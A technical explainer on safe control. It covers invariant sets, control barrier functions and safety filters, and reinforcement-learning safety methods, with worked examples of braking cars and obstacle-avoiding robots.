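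Many safe sets combine several constraints, such as limits on position and speed. The boundary then has corners, where the state is exactly at the limit of more than one constraint. Constraints at their limit are called active. For a set with flat faces, Horváth and colleagues show that the motion must satisfy the condition for every active constraint.

With the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, a velocity of (−1, 0.5) at the corner (1, 1) moves the state away from the first limit but past the second. The same velocity is safe at (1, 0), where only the first constraint is active.

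When a controller chooses the velocity, one action has to satisfy all the active constraints together. Let

ẋ₁ = 0.5 + u and ẋ₂ = 0.5 − u.

The action u = −0.5 prevents the state from crossing x₁ = 1, and u = 0.5 prevents it from crossing x₂ = 1, so checking each face without its corners would reveal no problem. But at the corner the controller would need both u ≤ −0.5 and u ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. Because x₁ + x₂ grows at rate 1 whatever the controller does, the system must eventually exceed one of the limits.

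### Ellipsoids and polytopes

A general shape has infinitely many boundary states, so checking each one is impractical. For linear systems, using an ellipsoid or a polytope reduces these checks to a finite calculation.

An ellipsoid is a set xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Under ẋ = Ax, the quantity xᵀPx changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. Horváth and colleagues show that the ellipsoid is invariant if and only if

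AᵀP + PA ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. In discrete time, with x_{k+1} = Ax_k, the condition is AᵀPA − P ⪯ 0.

Engineers usually want to find the ellipsoid and a controller together. With ẋ = Ax + Bu and the linear controller u = Kx, the matrix A becomes A + BK, and the condition contains products of the unknowns P and K. Such problems are hard in general. Legat and Jungers, in *Geometric control of algebraic systems*, describe the standard remedy, which is to search for W = P⁻¹ and Y = KW instead. The condition then becomes

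AW + WAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ⪯ 0.

This is linear in W and Y, so standard optimisation software can solve it efficiently.

A polytope is a bounded set with flat faces, written Gx ≤ b with one row of G and one entry of b for each face. It is invariant under ẋ = Ax if and only if there is a matrix H, with no negative entries off its diagonal, such that

HG = GA and Hb ≤ 0.

Each row of H gives a proof that the system cannot cross one face. For the square in which x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, suppose ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂. On the face x₁ = 1, ẋ₁ = −2 + x₂, which is at most −1 because another face limits x₂ to at most 1. The matching row of H contains the coefficients −2 and 1, and the corresponding entry of Hb is −2 + 1 = −1. In discrete time, H must have no negative entries, and the second condition becomes Hb ≤ b. A computer can find H by solving one linear optimisation problem per face.

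Legat and Jungers compare shapes on a cart whose position x₁, velocity x₂ and acceleration u must each stay between −1 and 1. The largest safe set is known exactly. It is the square of allowed positions and velocities, minus the states from which the cart cannot stop before the end of the track. In those states, x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and |x₁| > 1 − x₂²/2, so the boundary follows a curve like the car's stopping distance.

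The unit disc is controlled invariant for this cart. With u = −x₁, the state circles the origin as in Livesay's example. No ellipse inside the square has a larger area, so the disc shows how well ellipses can do on that measure. Polygons need more care. Cutting off a corner of the square with the straight line from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) gives a polygon inside the largest safe set, but the polygon is not invariant. At (0.6, 0.8), for example, a fully braking cart crosses the line, although it still stops safely at 0.92. The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) does work, and several shorter lines follow the curve more closely. Direct calculation gives these areas:

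| Shape | Share of the largest safe set |
|---|---|
| polygon with 6 faces | 82% |
| unit disc | 86% |
| polygon with 8 faces | 92% |
| polygon with 12 faces | 96% |
| polygon with 24 faces | 99% |

Ellipsoids cover a much smaller share of the permitted region as the number of variables grows. If every variable must stay between −1 and 1, the largest ellipsoid that fits is the unit ball. It fills 79% of that region for two variables, 52% for three, 8% for six and about 0.03% for twelve.

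A box in twelve dimensions has only 24 faces, and an ellipsoid centred at the origin takes only 78 numbers to describe, but a polytope that closely approximates a curved safe set can need far more faces. In *Polyhedral control design*, Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2025) note that polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded convex set as closely as desired, but that the number of faces generally grows exponentially with the number of variables. They still consider polytopes promising because modern software can handle thousands or even millions of faces.

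Legat and Jungers also try smooth shapes described by polynomials of higher degree. They take a quadrilateral that just fits in the largest safe set and measure each shape by the largest scaled copy of that quadrilateral that fits inside it. The copy is 81% of full size for the best ellipse, 91% for a shape of degree 4, and 98% for a shape of degree 20.

### Unions and intersections

The largest safe set exists because a union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant. For linear systems with convex limits, such as the cart, Legat and Jungers note that the convex hull of the union is controlled invariant too. (The convex hull also includes all the states on straight lines between members.)

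A union of ellipses is usually not an ellipse, however, so there may be no invariant ellipse that contains all the others. Which ellipse to choose then depends on what the designer wants it to include. For the cart, the unit disc has the greatest area, but the quadrilateral fits inside it only when shrunk to 71% of full size, compared with 81% for a tilted ellipse.

Intersections are less reliable. Suppose a vehicle moves forward at a constant 1 m/s and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Two barriers stand ahead:

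- 10 m ahead, a barrier runs from the left edge of the road to 1 m right of the centre line;
- 11 m ahead, another runs from the right edge to 1 m left of the centre line.

From the centre line, the vehicle can avoid either barrier alone by moving 1 m to the appropriate side, so its starting state is in the safe set for each barrier and therefore in their intersection. To avoid both, it would have to move 2 m left in the one second between them, which it cannot do. The intersection therefore contains an irrecoverable state and is not controlled invariant.

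The two safe sets rely on different steering, but the vehicle can follow only one course. If one fixed policy makes both sets forward invariant, their intersection is also forward invariant, because a trajectory that starts in both sets stays in both. A designer who computes a safe set for each hazard separately must still find one controller that keeps the system inside all of them.

### How the threshold changes the number of pieces

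A threshold can also split the inner set into separate pieces. Let

c = (x² − 1)².

The score is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 and rises to 1 at x = 0 between them. The inner set c < η depends on the threshold as follows:

| η | Inner set |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.22 < x < −0.71 and 0.71 < x < 1.22 |
| 1 | −1.41 < x < 0 and 0 < x < 1.41 |
| 1.44 | −1.48 < x < 1.48 |

There are two intervals for η up to 1 and one for larger η. The two intervals join at x = 0, where the slope of c is zero. For smooth scores with bounded sublevel sets, the number of pieces can change only when the threshold passes the score of a state where the gradient is zero. The gradient test for invariance is also unreliable at these thresholds.

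With η = 0.25, a controller that keeps the system in the inner set cannot move it from x = −1 to x = 1 in continuous time, because every route crosses the edge set. If the task requires the move, the designer has to accept a score of 1 on the way. Ultimate boundedness in the sense of Han and colleagues allows this crossing, but it also allows the system to settle in either piece, so it does not guarantee that the system reaches the useful one.

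In two dimensions, a similar score leaves a hole. The inner set of c = (x₁² + x₂² − 1)² is a ring when η is at most 0.25, for instance, and a full disc when η is above 1. (At η = 1, only the centre is missing from the disc.)

### Why smooth control cannot get everything past a hole

A hole matters when a controller has to bring every state to one goal. Suppose a robot moves in a plane with a single round obstacle, and a smooth feedback rule brings every state outside the obstacle safely to a stable goal. The following argument shows that no such rule exists:

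1. Choose a closed loop of starting states around the obstacle, and let all of them move for the same length of time.
2. Under smooth feedback, states that start close together remain close together over any fixed time. The loop may bend and stretch, but it never tears or touches the obstacle.
3. Every state near a given starting state on the loop also reaches the neighbourhood of the goal and stays there. Finitely many such groups cover the loop, so after some time the whole loop lies in a small disc around the goal, away from the obstacle.
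4. The loop can shrink to a point inside that disc. The whole motion would then have shrunk a loop around the obstacle to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

The same argument shows that the region of states drawn to a stable point has no holes. In three dimensions, a loop around a ball can slip off it, but a sphere of starting states enclosing the ball cannot. The argument also applies to a neural network with smooth outputs, so more training cannot remove this restriction.

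Staying safe is easier than reaching the goal. A robot that moves directly away from the obstacle whenever it comes close keeps the whole region outside it invariant. The robot can also satisfy ultimate boundedness with an inner set that surrounds the obstacle, because that property does not require all trajectories to end at the same point.

The obstruction does limit proofs that combine stability and safety. According to *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025), a strictly compatible pair of Lyapunov and barrier functions exists exactly when a single smooth Lyapunov function certifies both properties. By the loop argument, no such function can cover a safe set that surrounds an obstacle.

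### Stuck points

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a safety filter corrects a controller that would reach the goal if there were no obstacle. The filter can create undesired equilibria, which are states other than the goal where the system stops. They always lie on the boundary of the safe set. In the simplest case, the original controller pushes straight into the obstacle at such an equilibrium, and the filter cancels the push exactly. Choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set does not move the undesired equilibria.

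Mestres and colleagues show that, for one bounded, connected obstacle in the plane, the number k of stuck points is odd if each is either stable or a saddle. Of these, (k + 1)/2 are saddles, each of which attracts states along one curve and repels states on either side of it. The other (k − 1)/2 are stable, and each attracts a whole region of states.

Stable stuck points appear even in very simple systems. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, use a robot whose velocity is the control itself. The goal is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). Their controller tries to reduce

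V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂²

while a barrier condition keeps the robot out of the obstacle. From some starting states the robot stops at (0, 4.5), the point of the obstacle farthest from the goal.

The robot stays at (0, 4.5) because it would first have to increase V to get round the obstacle. V equals 10.125 there and rises in both directions along the obstacle's edge, to maxima of 12.15 at (±1.37, 3.6). If a safety filter corrects a controller that follows the steepest descent of V, the stuck points are (0, 4.5), which is stable, and the two maxima, which are saddles. This agrees with the formula for k = 3.

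Reis and colleagues give a sufficient condition for stability that compares the curvatures of V and the barrier function in every direction. With the numbers in their example, it holds only along the edge. That is enough here because the barrier condition and the pull of V together bring the robot to the edge from outside.

In three dimensions, a trajectory may circle forever instead of stopping. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which the state moves around the far side of a ball in a fixed circle and never reaches the goal.

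### Getting round the obstacle

A different Lyapunov function can remove the stable stuck point. If V is x₁² + x₂², it is highest at the far point of the disc, so the robot slides off to one side. The only stuck point is then a saddle, and only robots that start exactly behind the obstacle end there. Other robots escape but may be delayed. If the controller follows the steepest descent of V/2, each thousandfold reduction in the initial angle from the far point adds about 3.5 seconds to the escape.

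Training can have a similar effect. In an example from *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the initial controller had a stable stuck point that trapped a whole region of starting states. After training, all the plotted trajectories reached the goal, and their pattern suggested that one unstable stuck point remained. A single unstable stuck point is the best possible outcome for a linear controller with a safety filter and a round obstacle. But Mestres and colleagues give an example of a non-convex obstacle that has stable stuck points for every stabilising controller they consider.

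Reis and colleagues instead rotate V while the robot moves, so it never pushes straight into the obstacle at the boundary. They prove that this removes all stuck points on the boundary, and in their simulations the robot reached the goal from every start shown. But if the controller is continuous, the loop argument still applies, because the robot's positions still form an unbroken loop. Some starting states must then fail to reach the goal, even if the simulations did not include them.

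The controller has to break the loop to bring every state to the goal. It can do this with a discontinuous rule based on a line that runs from the obstacle directly away from the goal. Robots to the left of the line go round the left side of the obstacle, and all others go round the right. Two robots that start almost together on opposite sides of the line then separate, which breaks the loop.

This rule is sensitive to measurement errors near the line. If the robot's estimated position keeps switching sides, the robot may keep reversing direction. A switching controller with memory avoids this by keeping its chosen side until the robot is clearly on the other, say by 0.5 m. Measurement errors of 0.1 m then cannot make it switch back and forth.

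## How do control barrier functions keep a system inside a level set?

Nagumo's theorem restricts motion only on the boundary of a set. A controller based on that restriction alone could wait to brake the car until only the stopping distance remained, and would then have to brake fully at once. A control barrier function restricts motion throughout the set by limiting how fast the safety reserve h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h gets smaller.

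### The barrier condition

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if, at every state in a region that contains the set h ≥ 0, some permitted action achieves

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under any controller that always takes such an action, by their main theorem. The theorem assumes that the action varies smoothly enough with the state and that the gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary.

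The usual choice is α(h) = γh. With γ = 0.5 per second, a reserve of 15 m may shrink by at most 7.5 m per second, a reserve of 2 m by at most 1 m per second, and a reserve of zero not at all. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−0.5t).

A reserve of 15 m is therefore at least 5.5 m after 2 s and 2 m after 4 s. It may come arbitrarily close to zero but cannot fall below it.

On the boundary, α(h) is zero for any choice of α, so the condition there is always the same, as *Safe Output-Regulation Flows for Constrained Optimization via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out. It matches Nagumo's condition. The choice of α affects only how the system may approach the boundary.

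*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves that if a closed, bounded set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α, so the condition is no stricter than invariance for these sets. This can fail for unbounded sets, as in the paper's counterexample, where h = x₂ − x₁² and the motion gives ḣ = x₁h + 1. The set is invariant because ḣ is 1 on the boundary. But on the curve h = 1, ḣ decreases without limit as x₁ becomes more negative, so no value of α(1) is large enough to satisfy the condition.

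### Why the older condition was too strict

For the approaching car, let D be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the braking in m/s², negative if the car accelerates. The car's largest safe set is h ≥ 0 with h = D − 5 − v²/10. Since D falls at rate v and v falls at rate a,

ḣ = −v + va/5 = −v(1 − a/5).

Anything less than full braking (a = 5) makes h fall.

Barrier certificates, introduced in the 2000s to verify that systems avoid unsafe states, in effect required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. For the car, this means a ≥ 5 whenever it is moving towards the wall, at any distance. A car parked a kilometre away could never set off towards it. This is because ḣ ≥ 0 makes every inner superlevel set invariant, so a car with h = 900 would have to keep h ≥ 900, although safety requires only h ≥ 0. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021), in *High-order Barrier Functions*, call this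 condition too strong and restrictive.

With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

a ≥ 5 − 2.5h/v.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 60 − 5 − 40 = 15, so the car must brake at 5 − 37.5/20 = 3.125 m/s² or more. When h = 0, it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

Another early type of barrier function, such as B = 1/h, grows without limit as the system nears the boundary. It also lets the system approach the boundary without crossing it, but its very large values there are a drawback, and it has no meaning beyond the boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues therefore also developed the version that reaches zero at the boundary, which later work mostly uses.

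### The safety filter

A barrier condition does not choose the action. It only rules some actions out, so an existing controller can pursue its task and a safety filter can correct it when necessary. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over all u with ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

In many machines the action u enters the equation of motion linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition is then linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues report that controllers based on such programs had run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

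The car has only one action, so its filter simply takes the larger of the proposed braking and 5 − 2.5h/v. Suppose the driver always proposes to hold the current speed. At 20 m/s the filter changes nothing until h falls below 40, which happens 85 m from the wall. If the filter is switched on at 60 m, the car moves as follows:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | h | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
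| 0 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Braking peaks at about 4.1 m/s², and the car then slowly approaches the 5 m line without reaching it. With γ = 2 instead of 0.5, the filter would not intervene until 55 m and would then brake harder. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes this as the basic trade-off in choosing α. A steep α interferes less but may require more than the machine can deliver, while a shallow one slows the system far from any danger. With this car's h, the filter never requires more braking than the car has, because full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the set for every α.

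When an action has several components, the filter changes only the part that conflicts with the condition. For example, if a robot's action is its velocity, h is its distance from a wall, and α(h) = 0.5h, then at 2 m from the wall it can approach at no more than 1 m/s. If its controller proposes moving at 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. When the proposed velocity points straight at an obstacle, there is no sideways component to keep, which is how the stuck points described earlier arise.

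The same program can include a performance goal that it relaxes when the goal conflicts with safety. Ames, Xu and colleagues simulated a cruise control that should reach 22 m/s but must keep at least 1.8 s behind the car ahead, so h = D − 1.8v, where D is now the gap between the cars and v is the follower's speed. The program can miss the speed goal, with a penalty, but must always satisfy the barrier condition. The follower started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s. It reached 22 m/s while the gap was large and later slowed to the leader's speed. It also exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration, because the program did not yet include them.

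### When the action does not appear

An obvious barrier function for the car is h = D − 5, the distance to the 5 m line. It fails because its derivative is ḣ = −v, which contains no action. The condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5(D − 5).

Whether this condition holds depends only on the current state, not on the car's next action. It holds when the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, since 20 is less than 27.5, so the filter would accept even full acceleration. About half a second later, the car would be 50 m from the wall at 22.4 m/s, and the condition would fail for every action. By then the car would need 55 m to stop before the line.

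Control engineers say that this h has relative degree two, meaning that they must differentiate it twice before the action appears. High-order barrier functions handle such cases by turning the unusable condition into a new function. For the car, let

ψ = ḣ + γ₁h = γ₁(D − 5) − v,

and require ψ̇ ≥ −γ₂ψ. The action does appear in ψ̇ = a − γ₁v, so the filter can enforce

a ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂(D − 5).

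If ψ stays non-negative, then ḣ ≥ −γ₁h, so h stays non-negative too. The guarantee applies only to trajectories that start in the intersection of the sets where h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas prove that the corresponding intersection for a chain of any length is forward invariant and, if bounded, also attracts nearby trajectories.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues apply the linear version, which they call an exponential barrier function, to a walking robot that must place its feet on stepping stones. The robot's motors affect the acceleration of its foot, so a condition on the foot's position has relative degree two. One barrier function keeps the swinging foot inside a large circle, and another keeps it outside a smaller one. The circles are arranged so that the foot can only land on the stone. In simulation, both functions stayed non-negative.

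The construction assumes the actions are strong enough. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5, the car at 60 m and 20 m/s would have to brake at 20 − 13.75 = 6.25 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. The filter based on stopping distance required only 3.125 m/s². Setting both gains to 0.6 would help from this start, where braking would peak at about 4.9 m/s². But the set for those gains also contains a car 40 m away at 20 m/s, which cannot stop before the line.

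Within the set, the largest braking that the high-order condition can demand is γ₁v. A car that never exceeds 20 m/s can always supply this if γ₁ is 0.25. The price is a smaller set, with D ≥ 5 + 4v instead of D ≥ 5 + v²/10:

| Speed towards the wall (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Distance needed with γ₁ = 0.25 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 15 | 45 |
| 20 | 45 | 85 |

A high-order barrier function is easy to write down from a limit on position, but the designer still has to check that the actuators can produce the actions it requires. Ames, Xu and colleagues left open the question of how to handle higher relative degree and limited actions together. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) answers part of this question for linear systems. It gives an exact test for whether any action within the limits satisfies the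 barrier condition, and this test can help a designer choose the gains.

### Returning from outside the set

Noise or an inaccurate model may push a system out of a set that it should never leave in theory. For negative h, the right-hand side of ḣ ≥ −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise. With α(h) = 0.5h, a system that starts at h = −8 satisfies

h(t) ≥ −8e^(−0.5t).

The bound is above −1 after 2 ln 8 ≈ 4.2 s and above −0.1 after 8.8 s. It never reaches zero, so it does not guarantee that the system enters the original set. But for any ε between 0 and 8, the system reaches the larger set h ≥ −ε within 2 ln(8/ε) seconds and stays there.

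This is ultimate boundedness for every slightly enlarged set. In the notation of Han and colleagues, where h = η − c, the score c starts 8 above the threshold η and is less than 1 above it after 4.2 s. A designer who wants the score to end below η can build h with a slightly lower threshold or choose an α that is steeper near zero. For example, if h must rise at a rate of at least √|h| outside the set, it gets from −8 to zero within 2√8 ≈ 5.7 s.

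The barrier condition gives stronger guarantees than the averaged condition. Under the barrier condition, the score never exceeds its starting value on the way back to the level set, and a system that starts inside the set cannot leave. The theorem for the averaged condition allows an expected score above b + η and permits returns to the edge set until step N. But the barrier condition must hold at every state the system may visit, and checking it normally requires a model of the system.

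Ames, Xu and colleagues connect this return to the set to Lyapunov's method. The function that equals zero inside the set and −h outside it is a Lyapunov function, because it decreases wherever it is positive.

Keeping a system inside a set requires less than drawing outside states back to it. Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions*, show that a closed set is invariant if a function that is zero on its boundary and positive outside grows at a rate no greater than a constant multiple of its value. For example, under ẋ = x, the function x² grows at twice its value, so a state at zero stays there, although every other state moves away.

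The car can stay in its safe set but cannot always return to it. At 37 m and 20 m/s, h is −8, and the condition requires braking of 5 + 20/20 = 6 m/s². For any negative h, an approaching car would need to brake harder than its maximum of 5 m/s². Full braking only holds h at −8, so the car hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s. At 42 m and 20 m/s, h is −3, and the car stops 2 m from the wall after 4 s. It can then return to the safe set by reversing across the 5 m line about 1.1 s later, but h does not rise during the first 4 s, so the exponential bound fails here too.

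High-order barrier functions can also fail when the system starts outside their set, even if its actions are unlimited. The condition makes ψ return towards zero, but h may become negative while ψ is still negative. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates an object that moves towards a wall at 25 m/s and should stay at least 2 m away, with no limit on its acceleration. When the object starts 4 m from the wall, it satisfies the distance constraint but has ψ < 0, and the standard high-order filter does not prevent a crash.

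To remedy this, they build two boundaries into h, scaling it to be 0 at the desired distance and −1 at the wall. They then replace the term h in the second-order condition with h/(h + 1). Between the boundaries, this term acts like a spring that stiffens without limit as the object nears the wall. They prove that an object starting between the boundaries never reaches the wall, whatever its speed. In their simulations, the object returned towards the desired distance.

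The proof relies on unlimited acceleration. In the simulations, peak acceleration was between 200 and 5,500 m/s². In the hardest case, stopping from 25 m/s within 1 m, even constant braking would require about 310 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². For a real vehicle, the method would still need an h that accounts for the limits of the brakes.

### Choosing h when actions are limited

If no permitted action satisfies the condition, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution and the theorem no longer applies. Kim therefore distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which only describes a set that meets the constraint, from a valid one, for which the designer has shown that a suitable action exists at every state in the set. He criticises papers that choose a candidate from the geometry of the obstacles and then claim the guarantee for a valid function. Their conclusion that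 the system is safe depends on assuming that a safe controller exists.

Kim also argues that some demonstrations avoid the difficult part of the problem. A simulated robot whose actions set its velocity directly can stop instantly, so it can always stay safe near a fixed obstacle by not moving. Success with that robot is little evidence that a method will work on vehicles with inertia. Turning the barrier condition into a penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

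One way to choose h is to derive it from the machine's limits. Ames, Xu and colleagues do this for a car that must stay within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane. Their h is the distance remaining to the 0.9 m limit on the side the car is moving toward, minus the distance the car needs to stop moving sideways. It has the same form as h for the car facing a wall.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues give a more general recipe based on an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving:

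1. Choose a function ρ that must stay non-negative.
2. Simulate the manoeuvre from state x.
3. Let h(x) be the lowest value that ρ reaches.

With ρ = D − 5 and full braking, ρ is lowest when the car stops, so the recipe gives h = D − 5 − v²/10. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter has at least one permitted action everywhere in the set. The recipe turns the backup controller from the earlier braking test into a barrier function.

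The filter also needs the gradient of h, so it must calculate how a small change in the state would alter the whole manoeuvre. This takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Ames, Coogan and colleagues also describe searching for h among polynomials, which gives a formula in advance but may exclude many safe states. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify a barrier function for a nonlinear system with tight limits on its actions.

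### When several barriers conflict

A system with several constraints usually has one barrier condition for each. In the corner example from the previous section, ẋ₁ = 0.5 + u and ẋ₂ = 0.5 − u, and both variables must stay at or below 1. With h₁ = 1 − x₁, h₂ = 1 − x₂ and α(h) = 0.5h, the conditions are

u ≤ 0.5h₁ − 0.5 and −u ≤ 0.5h₂ − 0.5.

Adding the two conditions cancels u and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2, so the filter has no solution once x₁ + x₂ exceeds zero, well before the state reaches the corner. With γ = 5, the conditions would conflict only when h₁ + h₂ falls below 0.2. A steeper α only delays the conflict, though, because no action stops x₁ + x₂ from growing.

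By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear conditions on the action has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them cancels the action in the same way and leaves a contradiction. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* uses the lemma to find the states where some action satisfies several high-order conditions and the actuator limits together. If the system can leave that region, the designer has to change the gains or choose a smaller set. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise starts from the stated constraints and looks for a controlled invariant set inside them.

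*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that a common action exists at every state for a class of problems with upper and lower limits on several outputs, but adds that this alone does not make the system safe. The invariance theorem also requires the action to vary smoothly enough with the state. Kim warns that a filter's output may jump when a different constraint becomes active or when the software solves the program only approximately.

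## How do reinforcement learning methods draw the boundary?

Using a barrier function requires a formula for h and usually a model of how h will change. Reinforcement learning often has to start without either, so its methods estimate a quantity from trial runs and compare it with a threshold. They differ mainly in which quantity they estimate.

Two runs of the car show why the choice matters. In one, the car touches the wall for a single step and then gets out of range. In the other, it stands 9 m from the wall for ten steps. Ignoring the scores on the way in and out, the runs compare as follows:

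| Run | Total score | Worst score | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step at the wall | 10 | 10 | yes |
| ten steps at 9 m | 10 | 1 | no |

A limit on the worst score or on the chance of a crash separates the two runs, but a limit on the total does not.

### A budget for the total cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a control problem with a reward to maximise and a limit on the expected total cost of a run. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that LCPO modifies, solves it in small steps. Many other methods adjust a multiplier λ, as LSAC does:

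λ ← max(0, λ + κ(J − budget)).

Here J is the estimated expected total cost of the current policy, and κ is a small step size. If J is 14, the budget is 10 and κ is 0.05, then λ rises by 0.2 and the next policy update gives more weight to cost.

The budget applies to a policy as a whole, so it doesn't define a set of safe states. Whether a step at a score of 8 keeps the car within budget depends on the scores it has already accumulated and on what happens in other runs. A budget of zero is an exception, because a policy then has to avoid every state with a positive score. With any other budget, dividing states by how much of it remains would require each state to include a record of past scores.

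Discounting makes the budget harder to interpret. With γ = 0.9, a crash at the start counts as 10, but one 20 steps later counts as only 1.2. Standing at 9 m for the first ten steps counts as 6.5, much more than the late crash.

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *NLBAC*, object that cumulative budgets allow temporary violations and that multiplier methods can be sensitive to the step size κ. They compared CPO and several multiplier methods with their own method, which applies a barrier condition at every state. In three simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, the budget methods had more violations than theirs. The paper reports these results only as curves. The new method was also given barrier functions in advance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

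Chow and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the budget into a condition on each state. They start from a policy that already meets the budget. Let L(s) be that policy's expected remaining cost from state s, plus a small allowance ε for each remaining step. A new policy must satisfy

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

at every state. Applying this inequality repeatedly along a run shows that the new policy's expected total cost from the start is at most L there. If ε is small enough to keep L at the start within the budget, the new policy meets the budget too.

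Suppose the first policy has an expected cost of 6 over 20 steps and the budget is 10. Then ε can be (10 − 6)/20 = 0.2. At each step, the new policy may raise the expected next value of L by at most 0.2 above its value under the old policy. This argument requires no model if L can be obtained from data, but it requires a safe first policy and an exact L.

### The probability of failure

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Huh and Yang (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* that this probability is also an expected total cost, if they assign a cost of 1 to the first unsafe state in a run and 0 to every other state. A flag added to the state records whether the run has already reached an unsafe state.

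Let F(s, a) be the estimated probability of failure after action a in state s. If s is unsafe, F is 1. Otherwise, each observed step to a new state s′ updates the estimate:

F(s, a) ← (1 − τ)F(s, a) + τ Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) F(s′, a′),

where τ is a learning rate. For example, if F is 0.2, the average at the next state is 0.6 and τ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.24.

The threshold α is the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. Huh and Yang define the safe set under a policy as all states from which that policy fails with probability at most α. This set need not be forward invariant. For example, a system in a state with a 10% chance of failure may move, one time in ten, to a state where failure is certain.

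*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known versions of this idea. SQRL (2020) trains a safety critic, then uses it to constrain a policy for a new task. Recovery RL (2021) also trains a second policy, which takes over when the estimated risk of the proposed action is above the threshold.

A threshold on each action doesn't necessarily limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose the critic's estimate assumes that the recovery policy takes over after the next action. With α = 0.1, a task policy could then take an action with a 10% risk at every step, and each would pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of failure after ten such actions is about 65%.

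Huh and Yang avoid this by applying the condition of Chow and colleagues to the probability of failure, so that the allowances in a run total at most α. They choose the policy with the lowest estimated risk among those that meet the condition. They prove that each new policy keeps the old safe set and may enlarge it, and that the algorithm stays within the tolerated risk during learning. The proof assumes no approximation error, so it doesn't cover the neural networks they use for larger problems.

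The method initially counts states it has never visited as certain failures, so a cautious controller would never enter them and correct that estimate. In one example with five cells in a row, the controller has learned that moving left from the third cell is safe but has never visited the fourth. A tolerance of 10% lets it step right with a probability of up to 0.1. If it usually returns safely, the fourth cell joins the safe set.

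### The worst score still to come

Reachability critics estimate V_R, the worst future score under the best control. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted update for learning it from data:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ)c(s) + γ max{c(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

The threshold here is η, in the same unit as the danger score, and an exact V_R would give the largest safe set.

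However, discounting makes distant danger look smaller. For the doomed car at 30 m and 20 m/s, V_R is 10, but the discounted value depends on how often the controller acts:

| Steps per second | γ | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 8.5 |

With η = 5, the middle row puts the doomed car in the safe set even though the critic has made no error. The discounted value never exceeds V_R, so its sublevel set can be too large but never too small. Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces the problem but slows learning.

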